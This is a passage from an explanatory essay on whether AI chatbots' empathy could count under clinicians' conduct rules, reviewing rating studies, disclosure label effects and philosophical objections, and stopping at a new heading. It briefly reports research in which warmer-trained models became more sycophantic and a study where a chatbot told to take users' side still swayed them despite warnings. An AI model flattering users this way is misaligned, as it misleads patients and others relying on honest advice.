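Jeremy Howick, who directs a centre for empathic healthcare at the University of Leicester and co-wrote the 2025 review, blames the health system. In Howick (2025), *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, he points out that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, that they have to follow set protocols, and that at least a third of family doctors report burnout. He argues that if the system makes doctors work like bots, it is unsurprising that actual bots outperform them. He recommends cutting paperwork, allowing enough time for consultations and teaching empathic communication properly.

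If he is right, the ratings compare a chatbot with clinicians in bad conditions and are weak evidence of what clinicians could do in good ones. The gap is smaller when AI is compared with human writers in general, which fits this explanation. But other results fit it poorly. Some of the largest gaps come from Reddit, where physicians chose to answer and were not under clinic time pressure. Of the two studies of clinicians writing to their own patients, one found a modest gap and the other found that the clinicians scored higher. The psychology-trained writers had one and a half to two hours for 10 to 17 replies and still scored below the models. Overload probably explains part of the gap, but none of these studies measured it directly.

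Howick also writes that the raters used validated tools, which contradicts his own review. His point that none of the 15 studies measured harm, such as a missed warning sign, is better supported.

### Live consultations and real patients

A doctor in a consulting room can notice a patient's hesitation, lower her own voice, or stay silent for a while, as in Howick's example of sitting in silence with a dying patient. Written replies leave all of this out, so a study of live conversation is a much better test of the conduct rules.

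In one study from the 2025 review, a randomised trial at a hospital reception in China, patients spoke to a system based on GPT-3.5 and heard its answers as audio, with a human supervising. Raters gave the system higher empathy scores than the reception nurses, but they scored only written transcripts, so the trial did not compare voices.

In a more demanding test, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI co-clinician, an experimental Google system that sees and hears the patient over live video. One part of the system talks to the patient while another tracks symptoms and possible diagnoses and tells the first what to ask next. Ten resident physicians (qualified doctors in specialist training) played patients in 20 scripted cases. Each case went to the Google system, a simpler version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and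 one of three primary care physicians. The researchers repeated half of the cases with a second resident, making 120 consultations in total. After each consultation, the resident scored the doctor or AI.

The physicians matched or outperformed AI co-clinician on every general measure, and their lead in perceived empathy was among the largest. AI co-clinician significantly outperformed GPT-Realtime on every general measure except empathy (13 of 14), so a system with much better medical reasoning did not come across as clearly more empathic.

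Some weaknesses in the study may have favoured the physicians. The residents knew when they were talking to a human, and people tend to rate the same words lower when they believe an AI wrote them. The residents were also doctors rating other doctors. On the other hand, Google developed the system, so it had no obvious reason to understate the system's performance.

Measuring empathy also proved difficult. In the ten cases that two residents played, their empathy rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement was about zero on another item, which covered how far the doctor sought, detected, acknowledged and tried to address the patient's concerns. Paragraph 23 of *Good medical practice* requires something very similar. Each resident had a separate consultation, so they may have accurately judged different behaviour. Either way,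 a single score on this item is weak evidence of whether a doctor or a system meets that duty.

The residents were still acting. The closest evidence for ratings from people who were actually ill comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a primary care clinic in Boston, 100 patients with urgent appointments first chatted by text with AMIE, another Google system, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. The patients filled in questionnaires afterwards, including one named after the General Medical Council that asks patients about their doctors. They reported high satisfaction, and their attitudes towards AI improved.

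Unlike the raters in the earlier studies, these patients were rating a conversation about their own illness. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a clinician would have scored higher or lower. A physician also watched each chat, then talked to the patient to correct errors and answer concerns before the patient filled in the questionnaire, so some of the satisfaction may be due to the physician. The volunteers were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, and the researchers excluded people who came about their mental health, for whom empathy might matter most.

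### Does displayed empathy improve health?

According to Howcroft and colleagues, research on human clinicians links empathic care with less pain and anxiety and with greater satisfaction, but an empathic chatbot may not have the same effects. An empathic clinician may help by comforting the patient, and also by listening long enough to hear about the symptom that changes the diagnosis. A chatbot's reply could provide the comfort without the listening. The reviewers call the clinical relevance of their finding uncertain, though they think a gap of this size might matter.

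Trials of chatbots for depression come closer to an answer, because they measure symptoms. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues) combined 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants. On average, people who used a chatbot had fewer symptoms than the control groups (standardised mean difference −0.46). But the confidence interval ran from −1.02 to 0.10, so the trials are compatible with anything from a large benefit to none.

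In these trials, people were more likely to keep using chatbots that responded to their emotions, but emotional responsiveness was less consistently linked to improved symptoms. This is weak evidence about empathy, because the trials did not randomly assign people to warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot, so the more responsive chatbots may have differed in other ways too. Still, the pattern suggests that displayed empathy could keep people using a chatbot without improving their symptoms.

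If warmth makes the woman with the red line more likely to return to the chatbot, it could help her through three weeks of waiting or persuade her to cancel the appointment. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based AI is unlikely to cause harm through a lack of empathy. Even if they are right, it could still cause harm through false reassurance. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong.

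There is firmer evidence that AI can help patients understand their medical results. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language. Patients scored 7.98 out of 10 for comprehension with the simplified reports and 5.23 without them, and consultations took 70% less time. The woman's chatbot also explained her result, and that may have helped her sleep as much as its sympathy did.

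## Does the empathy still help when people know it comes from a machine?

The clinicians in the Ayers study scored replies without knowing which ones a chatbot had written, but patients will usually know. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) notes that recent legislation requires AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, to state at the start of a conversation and periodically afterwards that the user is not talking to a human. A professional rule could therefore rarely rely on people mistaking an AI's kindness for a person's. If the comfort depended on that mistake, clinics could not honestly provide the benefit suggested by the high scores in blind comparisons.

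### The same words under two names

Researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote them by showing people the same text under different labels. They tell one group that the message came from an AI and another that it came from a person. Any difference between the groups' ratings, beyond chance, comes from that belief and is called the label effect.

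A fuller design also varies who really wrote the text, which gives four combinations of AI or human text with an AI or human label. In two of them the label is false, and researchers usually tell participants this afterwards. Disclosure laws prohibit one of these two, labeling AI text as human. So the comparison that matters most for a rule is between AI text and human text when both are labeled truthfully.

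In an early experiment, reported in *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked participants to describe a difficult situation of their own and gave them a reply written by either Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, or a person. Participants then rated how heard and understood they felt and how connected they felt to the responder. According to Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, the AI's replies scored higher on every measure, but replies labelled as human scored higher than those labelled as AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, report that AI and human replies in this experiment scored equally when both were labelled truthfully, so disclosure removed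 the AI's advantage.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 participants, that isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. Participants described an emotional experience and read a reply, which was always written by an AI but which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. Those who believed a human had answered rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

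The label had a modest effect. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that in the first study, the human label raised general empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. By the same calculation as for the clinical comparisons, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would give a higher score than one who saw the AI label about 60% of the time. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people and found a larger gap of 0.47 standard deviations. Both of Zhao's groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so even people who thought a machine had answered them saw a good deal of empathy in the reply.

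The effect of labelling a reply as human or AI varied across the three components of empathy. In some of the studies, the researchers prompted the model to stress recognising the person's feelings, sharing them, or wanting to help. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference to replies that stressed recognition, but replies that stressed shared feeling or concern seemed more empathic when readers thought a human had written them. Zhao's results followed the same pattern. This makes sense if readers consider what a machine could be capable of, because a machine might well work out that someone is frightened, but it is hard to believe that the machine is frightened too.

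Empathy in the clinical sense, which rests on understanding, keeps much of its effect when people know it comes from a machine, but compassion loses more because it includes concern. It therefore matters how a rule defines these terms.

Labeling medical advice as AI-generated can also make it seem less empathic. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four exchanges in which someone asked about a problem such as acid reflux or quitting smoking. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. In the first of two experiments, readers rated the answers as less empathic (by 0.27) and less reliable (by 0.28) when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a physician, but no harder to understand. Ratings were no better when readers were told, accurately,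 that a physician and an AI had worked together than when they were told that an AI had worked alone.

In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved. This could matter more than the empathy score, because a kind explanation does little good if the patient ignores the advice. But the participants were imagining someone else's illness, and people who rate AI advice lower may still want to use the service. When the researchers offered a link to it, 18.5% of the AI group saved the link, compared with 19.3% of the physician group.

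### Two experiments in which the label hardly mattered

Festor and colleagues expected that labeling the source of a text would affect how people rated it, but they mostly did not find this effect. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each participant rated five pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup, drawn from a set written half by people and half by GPT-4.

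In the first experiment, with 641 people, the advice carried a human label, an AI label or no label. Whatever the label, GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice on overall quality (by 0.41), cognitive empathy (0.50) and motivational empathy (0.34). Neither the true author nor the label made a significant difference to emotional empathy. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page beside a picture of a person or a robot. The AI label lowered overall quality by 0.26 and emotional empathy by 0.21, but GPT-4's authorship raised quality by about twice as much as the label lowered it.

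The label may have had a slightly larger effect than these results suggest. In the first experiment, the AI label had the lowest average ratings of the three labels on every measure, for both human and AI texts. For example, the average quality rating for GPT-4's advice was 4.13 out of 5 under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label. The researchers also used a strict significance threshold of 0.01, and three of the label effects they set aside across the two experiments would have passed the more common threshold of 0.05. Readers' beliefs about the author probably had a small effect, and the wording a larger one.

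The label effect may have been smaller than in the other studies because many participants barely noticed the label. In the first experiment, the researchers dropped 288 of the 931 people recruited because they could not correctly recall their instructions, which included what they had been told about the author. Dropping them should, if anything, make a label effect easier to find, since those who stayed had paid attention. But if nearly a third of people forget a label during a nine-minute task, it probably made little impression on many of the others. The larger effects in the second experiment, where the label was harder to miss and 103 people failed the check, support this explanation.

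Dropping so many people also weakens the comparison. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but who remembered them was not random. The remaining groups had 268 people with the AI label, 218 with the human label and 155 with no label, and they may have differed in ways that affected their ratings.

Another possible reason is that the participants judged advice to a hypothetical friend, whereas Yin's and Rubin's participants had just described something that had happened to them. Someone who has written about a parent's death has more reason to care whether anybody read it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' results fit this account. Their 556 participants judged replies to other people's experiences and rated the AI's as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. Participants still rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than human writers' replies when they knew who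 had written each one.

But Reis's participants were also reading about other people, and they did show a label effect. Perhaps who wrote the text matters more in medicine, where a reader depends on the writer's competence as well as their kindness. Festor and colleagues suggest that people in acute need, for example in palliative care, might be more reluctant than their participants to accept an AI's empathy.

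The choice of texts may also have affected the results. The researchers picked the advice that earlier readers had found most human, so people who saw the AI label found little in the text to confirm it. A typical chatbot reply follows a familiar template, which might keep reminding readers that a machine wrote it.

### When people already know

The experiments above compare an AI label with a human label. Legally required disclosure is different because it tells people something they may already know. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this kind of disclosure in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", while others saw no banner.

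The banner had no detectable effect on how understood, validated and cared for people felt, or on anything else the researchers measured. Longer warnings that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust, but people felt just as understood. These warnings also didn't reliably change how right people thought they were or whether they intended to repair the relationship. That is worrying, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side.

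This doesn't contradict Rubin's findings. People who haven't been told that a human is answering their chat probably assume they are talking to a machine, so they learned nothing new from the banner. Rubin's participants held different beliefs about who was answering them.

| Study | Whose situation | Labels compared | Effect of the AI label on rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | The reader's own | AI or human | −0.34 |
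| Zhao | The reader's own | AI or human | −0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | An imagined patient's | AI or physician | −0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | An imagined friend's | AI or human | −0.21, emotional empathy only |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The reader's own | AI or no label | None detected |

If this reading is right, disclosure reduces the benefit of empathy most where people would otherwise have believed a person was writing, such as in a message from their clinic's account. It makes little difference on a chatbot's own website. The woman with the red line knew she was writing to a machine when she pasted in her results, so a banner saying so would probably not have kept her from sleeping that night.

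Telling people they are talking to an AI does not protect them from every effect of its displayed empathy. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* found that users who understood the difference between AI and human empathy still let the AI's empathy influence what they revealed. It also suggests that the empathy may make people wrongly believe their information is private. A clinic that told patients they were talking to an AI would be honest with them, but it would still need to protect what they said.

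### The advantage of not being judged

Sometimes people may feel better because the comfort comes from a machine. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked people to imagine arriving late for work after a traffic jam and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Participants then wrote about the encounter and heard a supportive message. Everyone heard the same recorded message, but some believed it came from a coworker and others from an AI.

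The 298 people in the AI group were less afraid that their supporter would judge them than the 302 in the coworker group (by 0.44), and less anxious (by 0.57). In a second study, with 1,099 people, the AI label also did better than the label of a stranger on a support hotline. In a separate survey, people had rated humans' capacity for negative judgment at 6.20 out of 7 and AI's at 3.76. They also expected far less empathy from AI (2.69 against 6.41), which makes it easier for an AI to exceed expectations.

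Raveendhran and Foulk ran these two label studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although a later study with real conversations pointed the same way. The scenario is also unusually favorable to a machine, since someone who has just been told off for being late has good reason to worry about a colleague's opinion. A patient with a frightening blood test has less to be ashamed of, and the researchers limit their claims to minor upsets. Still, a patient who needs to admit how much she drinks might find that easier with something she knows is not a person.

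### People still choose a person

People's ratings of a reply don't necessarily show whom they want it from. Many of Rubin's participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than receive an AI reply immediately. Accounts of how long they would wait differ. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), a release from a charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, mentions days or weeks. The magazine Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, while the other 60% preferred an immediate chatbot reply.

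Comfort that arrives two years late is of little use, so people who say they would wait that long are probably objecting to the chatbot more than planning to wait. It is more telling that some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, even if they got no reply, because an AI could not give them that by improving its wording.

In three of four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and the reply came from the source they chose. They picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them.

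The AI's lead depended on which humans it was compared with. It was about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale against undergraduate research assistants, but only about 0.2 against a selected set of good human replies, some of them by trained crisis responders. This is relevant to rules for professionals because it suggests that skilled people come close to an AI when readers know who wrote each reply.

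In the fourth study, 148 participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They chose a human 58% of the time. The researchers then obtained real replies to up to two of the situations, and the AI replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human ones on both empathy and feeling heard. However, each reply came from the type of responder the participant had chosen for that situation, so participants were comparing human and AI replies to different situations. The human writers had a harder task if participants chose humans for their more difficult problems.

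The preference for humans was also not universal, since about a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. The human responders were all strangers, so the studies can't show how an AI would compare with a friend or a longtime doctor.

### Empathy as a forecast

If people find an AI's replies more comforting, why do so many choose a human? Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University and a co-author of the Rubin study, proposes an answer in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). She suggests that empathy both comforts people in the moment and changes what they expect from the other person, such as how close the two will be and whether that person will stand by them later. Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to when they next need help.

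A signal like this works only if people who don't care are less likely to send it. Suppose that half of your acquaintances would help you in a crisis. If you were bereaved, 80% of them would write you a long, thoughtful message, and so would 30% of the others. When such a message arrives, the chance that its sender would help you rises from 50% to 73%, because 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73. Now suppose that software writes the message in a second and 95% of each group send one. The chance stays at 50%. The message may be better written, but you can no longer learn anything about the sender from it. These invented figures illustrate why Perry thinks that empathy loses this function when it takes little effort or is automated.

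In her talk *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) described experiments in which the effort people believed a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived. Her account also fits the finding that the label affects shared feeling and concern more than recognition. An accurate description of your fear is useful however much effort it took to write, but an expression of concern is worth more if someone will act on it.

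Wenger's participants thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they discounted its empathy because it took little effort. Perhaps they took "effort" to mean length and detail, or answered as if the AI were a person. In the second study, however, each extra point of perceived effort went with a full extra point of rated empathy for human replies and only about 0.6 for AI replies.

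It is less clear whether the theory applies to doctors, because a doctor has a professional duty to his patient whether or not he writes kindly, so she doesn't have to infer his commitment from the warmth of a message. But that duty leaves him a lot of discretion, and she may reasonably want to know whether he would fit her in on Monday if her joints got worse. A considerate note from him is some evidence that he would, while one from a chatbot is evidence that the chatbot will be considerate again. That has some value when she can't reach her doctor, but it won't get her an appointment.

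### What a rule could rest on these findings

AI's ratings when its replies are honestly labeled could give some support to counting them under a conduct rule that requires sensitive communication. The support is strongest for explaining a result and acknowledging a patient's worry, because disclosure lowers ratings of cognitive empathy least. Blind comparisons leave out the effect of disclosure, so they are not enough on their own. Subtracting Reis's label effect of 0.27 from AI's pooled advantage of 0.87 over clinicians would leave 0.60, and would lower the chance that its reply is rated above a clinician's from 73% to about 66%. This estimate is rough because it combines different raters, texts and models, and nobody has measured the result directly.

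The findings give much less support to counting an AI's reply as compassion. Readers discount expressions of concern most when they know that no person is behind them. If Perry is right, this isn't simply prejudice, because readers have noticed that the words no longer predict that anyone will help. A message that doesn't assure patients that somebody will look after them can't satisfy a rule meant to give that assurance, however highly they rate the message.

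The label effect is also an unsafe basis for a rule. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may be getting used to friendly AI, and Zhao wonders whether attitudes to AI assistance are changing in the same way. If the dislike of AI empathy faded, a ban based on it would lose its justification. The preference for a human is a better basis for a narrower requirement that patients who want a person can have one, because that requirement would still protect those patients even if they became a minority.

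Most of these experiments lasted minutes and recruited people online, and none followed patients through a serious illness. So they can't show whether a patient who knowingly accepts comfort from an AI on the first night would still accept it in the third month of treatment.

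## Is it empathy if nothing is felt?

People who rate an AI's concern lower once they know its source may be reacting to nothing more than a label. According to the authenticity objection, they are right to discount it, because concern that nobody feels isn't concern. The worry is common in writing about therapy. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review, counted 29 articles out of 101 that raised empathy or the lack of humanness. As an argument about professional duties, the objection runs like this:

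1. A professional has a duty to empathise with the people she serves.
2. Empathising involves feeling something with a person, or being concerned for them.
3. An AI neither feels anything nor is concerned for anyone.
4. So an AI's words cannot discharge the duty, however kind they sound.

### Is there a duty to empathise?

The objection works only if the professional must actually empathise. But the British doctor's duty of kindness and the American physician's duty of compassion don't mention empathy, and examiners can mark only behaviour. A defender could reply that the duty is to treat patients as an empathic person would, but then the conclusion no longer follows, because someone can do that without being empathic, just as a shy host can act sociably.

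Doctors haven't always thought they had a duty to empathise. *Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in Medical Work* (Vinson and Underman, 2025) describes a shift from "detached concern", which meant playing down emotions and concentrating on the science, to clinical empathy. If the duty had always existed, many doctors who believed in detachment were breaching it. The newer norm is also largely about conduct. Medical schools teach students to greet patients, sit beside them and make eye contact, listen without interrupting, and touch a shoulder in comfort. Vinson and Underman think consumerism and corporate medicine prompted the change, which we wouldn't expect if doctors had an ancient duty to feel.

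The premise is more plausible in some settings than in others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes AI that assists patients from AI that provides therapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness, where many clinicians think patients must feel truly cared for. The woman with the red line might move from the first setting to the second. On Friday night she needed an explanation and some reassurance. If she has lupus, she will need years of treatment from people who take an interest in how she is doing.

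### Does a clinician have to feel anything?

Some definitions of empathy require feeling. *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, a philosopher's article in The Conversation, requires the empathiser to feel what it is like to have the other person's emotions. Howcroft and colleagues answer that this is stricter than the usual clinical definition, which is based on understanding. Neither definition can settle what a doctor owes her patients. A better defence of the premise would show that feeling contributes something to care.

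Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, try to show this. They describe clinical empathy as imagining what a particular moment means to a particular patient, guided by one's own emotions and by the patient's emotional shifts. They credit it with three benefits:

- Patients give a fuller history. At first they drop hints, saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and they reveal more once they sense that the doctor has registered why it matters.
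- Patients follow treatment more often, because they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried about worrying things. Patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations.
- Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis coped better and looked for treatment and support groups more actively.

All three benefits depend on what the patient perceives. The evidence suggests that patients do better when they believe their doctor is worried, and a doctor who hides her boredom well could presumably produce the same belief. Producing it would be harder for an AI, because patients who know they are talking to a machine doubt that it shares their feelings, but patients' attitudes could change.

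Montemayor and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that people don't discover they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. On this view, a friend's sadness moves people first, and that guides what they imagine, whereas an AI can only infer by applying general patterns to a case. People don't work out that a friend is sad by comparing her posture with their own. This account may well describe how empathy usually works, but a patient mostly cares whether her doctor understood, not how. A doctor whose temperament is very unlike her patient's may also have to infer a good deal.

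They write that the giver of empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular inner experience, so their case doesn't rest on AI's lack of feeling. The giver does need to pay attention to the other person, guided by an intention to help. They think AI has neither the attention nor the intention, so any care it gives is right only by accident.

"Accident" is an odd word for a chatbot reliably picking out what is frightening someone, just as it would be for an insulin pump delivering the right dose. The claim makes more sense if it is about motive, meaning that the chatbot doesn't pick out the fear for the patient's sake. If so, the premise that empathy involves feeling or concern combines two separate requirements, and some of the objection's most careful defenders need only the concern.

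Concern might matter because it changes what a clinician notices. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls a patient with abdominal pain whom she saw as a medical student. She diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and was pleased with herself. Her supervisor asked the same questions, but noticed that the patient was looking at the ground and gently told her that she seemed worried. The patient's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. The supervisor later told Chida, "When you care, you get a feel for it."

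The supervisor in that story had also known the patient for a long time and had far more experience than a student, and either could explain what he saw. Chida adds that AI only reasons with the input it receives and can't decide what deserves attention. That is too strong, since Google's experimental systems already ask patients questions and one of them watches the patient on video. Researchers could test whether these systems would have noticed a woman looking at the floor. If they did, the argument that a clinician must care in order to notice such things would be much weaker.

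### The exhausted doctor

Doctors often don't feel what they show. *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (Larson and Yao, 2005) compares them with flight attendants and bill collectors, whose work researchers had studied as "emotional labour" since Arlie Hochschild's *The Managed Heart* (1983). Emotional labour means managing the emotions one has and shows to present a certain image.

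Larson and Yao distinguish two ways for doctors to show empathy. In deep acting, a doctor uses imagination and her own memories to bring about real empathy, much as a method actor would. In surface acting, she produces the behaviour without the feeling or the understanding. They prefer deep acting, which they believe makes doctors better healers and protects them from burnout. But they accept surface acting when real empathy seems out of reach, for example with a patient whose values are entirely different from the doctor's. Their paper is a proposal, not an experiment, so it can't show that deep acting works better. Larson says in a University of Washington release that health professionals should show empathy "even when it's hard to do so".

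Suppose the woman's doctor calls her at the end of a twelve-hour day and feels nothing except tired. The doctor says it must have been horrible to read that result alone, waits for an answer, and explains the test. No medical board would discipline the doctor for this, and most patients would be grateful. If the doctor's performed kindness satisfies the code, an AI's kindness can't fall short merely because it is performed.

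One difference is that the doctor is capable of feeling empathy, even if she feels none tonight. It's hard to see how that capacity helps the patient in front of her, but it may matter over a career. Larson and Yao treat surface acting as a fallback, and a doctor who had never felt for a patient would seem to be missing something, though she would probably keep her licence.

The doctor's reason for ringing is a better candidate. She wanted to go home, but she rang because she thought the patient needed a call or because she thought it was her job. Either way, she put the patient's interests ahead of her own comfort, which is a kind of concern even without warm feeling. The chatbot gave up nothing to write its reply. The doctor's words are also part of how she treats the patient over time. If the patient mentions that her joints have hurt since spring, the doctor can bring the appointment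 forward, and the patient can expect her to.

So a tired doctor's acted kindness has a commitment behind it. *Why care resists coding* makes a similar point from care ethics, which bases morality on people's vulnerability and their need for one another. It warns that AI may reproduce the surface of empathy without the responsiveness to vulnerable people that gives empathy its moral weight. Some doctors lack this responsiveness too. One who performs kindness only to avoid complaints, and forgets the patient as soon as the call ends, is not obviously better than the chatbot. The review of mental health chatbots cites researchers who concede that not all professionals excel at sensing what is wrong with a patient, and who think AI could make care more consistent.

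### Empathy that costs nothing

Perry emphasizes effort. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), she observes that AI "entails no emotional or time cost" (quoted in Tagesson and Stenseke, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, 2024). People have limited time and energy, so someone who gives you some of theirs has chosen you over something else. An AI that consoles everyone can't show you that you matter in particular. This argument goes beyond her later account of empathy as a forecast of help, because it implies that the choice would have value even if no help followed.

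Tagesson and Stenseke reply that the worth of empathy can't depend on how the recipient regards it. A parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts it, and therapy can be valuable to people who distrust therapists. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. The people they hugged would hardly think the hugs less genuine because of what the huggers had learned. This reply seems to miss Perry's point, because the huggers still chose whom to hug, whether or not they believed empathy was limited.

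Their other suggestion is a personalised AI that treats one person as more important than any other. It would no longer console everyone alike, but a company or a customer would have chosen that person, and the AI could not have preferred somebody else. Friendship seems to require being able to prefer somebody else. Medicine may not, because doctors don't choose their patients either. A clinic assigns them, and doctors owe them all equal kindness, including the ones they dislike. Perry's argument therefore explains what an AI friend lacks better than it explains what a professional owes. Part of it still applies to medicine, since a doctor who stays another ten minutes with a patient while the waiting room is full has shown that something about the case matters to her.

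For a professional, partiality looks more like a defect. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues point out in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) that people tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers, and feel it more readily for their own ethnic or religious group. When the researchers gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic psychology experiments, its expressions of empathy didn't weaken over time or differ between groups, and it declined to break rules of fairness for someone it had sympathised with.

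These were the researchers' own informal tests of an early model, so they are weak evidence that AI treats people equally. A model can also word a few replies even-handedly more easily than it can give even-handed advice. Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that constant sympathy has a drawback. An AI that validates everything may validate someone's wish to exploit a partner.

They deliberately leave aside whether AI empathy is real, so their praise of it doesn't challenge the premise that an AI feels nothing. But it does raise a problem for a duty to feel empathy. If doctors' felt empathy runs out by the evening and favours people like themselves, they can't fulfil a rule that promises it to every patient. A rule requiring them to behave kindly, even when they are tired or partial, makes more sense.

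### What goes on inside an AI

Researchers still disagree about whether the emotion-related patterns inside Claude amount to emotion in any sense, so it is less certain than many writers assume that an AI neither feels nor cares.

John Danaher (2019), in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, defends ethical behaviourism, which offers a way to act without settling the question. We can't observe another person's pain, so we infer it from a limp or a groan. Feelings may be the real reason we owe people anything, but behaviour is our only evidence of those feelings, so consistent behaviour must be enough to justify believing we have those duties. Danaher imagines someone learning that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based biology. If the spouse is as loving as ever, it would be cruel to stop treating them as a person. Likewise, if a robot behaves much like a being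 to whom we owe duties, either we owe the robot the same duties or we must reconsider whether that behaviour was good evidence.

Danaher writes about what people owe robots, and he doesn't argue that a robot's kindness can fulfil a duty to a patient. But his reasoning extends to patient care. If a doctor's consistent kindness is enough reason to believe that she cares, the same kindness from an AI should be enough reason to believe that it does.

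The word "consistent" makes this harder for a chatbot than it first appears. Danaher describes a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him running down the street the next day, his behaviour gives you reason to think he was faking, without your having to look inside him. A chatbot might write that it is worried about the woman, but it will not ask after her on Sunday unless she opens the app. Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used words suggesting that it shared their feelings, while also stating that it could not share feelings as humans do. This contradiction would be decisive coming from a friend, but it is less so from a chatbot, because developers train it to produce both the sympathy and the disclaimer.

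Newer systems could do better on this test. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of AI programs that pursue goals over many steps and might order tests or adjust doses on their own. If such a system asked the woman about her joints three days later and moved her appointment, its behaviour would look much more like a concerned doctor's.

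Jilles Smids disputes the method in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020). He argues that the theory is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation, which means believing whatever would best explain the behaviour, but that the robot's design and its designers' intentions are then relevant too. Developers trained the chatbot on a great deal of human consolation and then trained it to be helpful, which explains its kind sentences fairly well without supposing that it feels any concern. Danaher's reply to a similar objection from another philosopher is that natural selection and upbringing produced human kindness too, and we don't discount it for that reason.

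For a chatbot that only writes replies, Smids seems to have the better argument. A doctor's training also explains her phrases, but it doesn't fully explain why she rang at nine in the evening, whereas concern does. But Danaher counts all observable patterns as behaviour, including the workings of a brain, so under his theory, what researchers find inside a model should count as evidence too.

Uncertainty about whether an AI feels anything is only a weak reason to count its empathy. A patient who needs to know that someone will look after her is not much reassured to hear that nobody can rule out that the chatbot cares. Montemayor and colleagues go further, arguing that even a conscious machine would lack the motivation that empathy requires. That was easier to assume in 2021 than it is now. Ranisch and Salloch review accounts on which agency comes in degrees and need not involve mental states.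 On such an account, an AI that works towards a patient's recovery might have something like an intention to help her long before anyone could say whether it feels anything.

### Is simulated care a deception?

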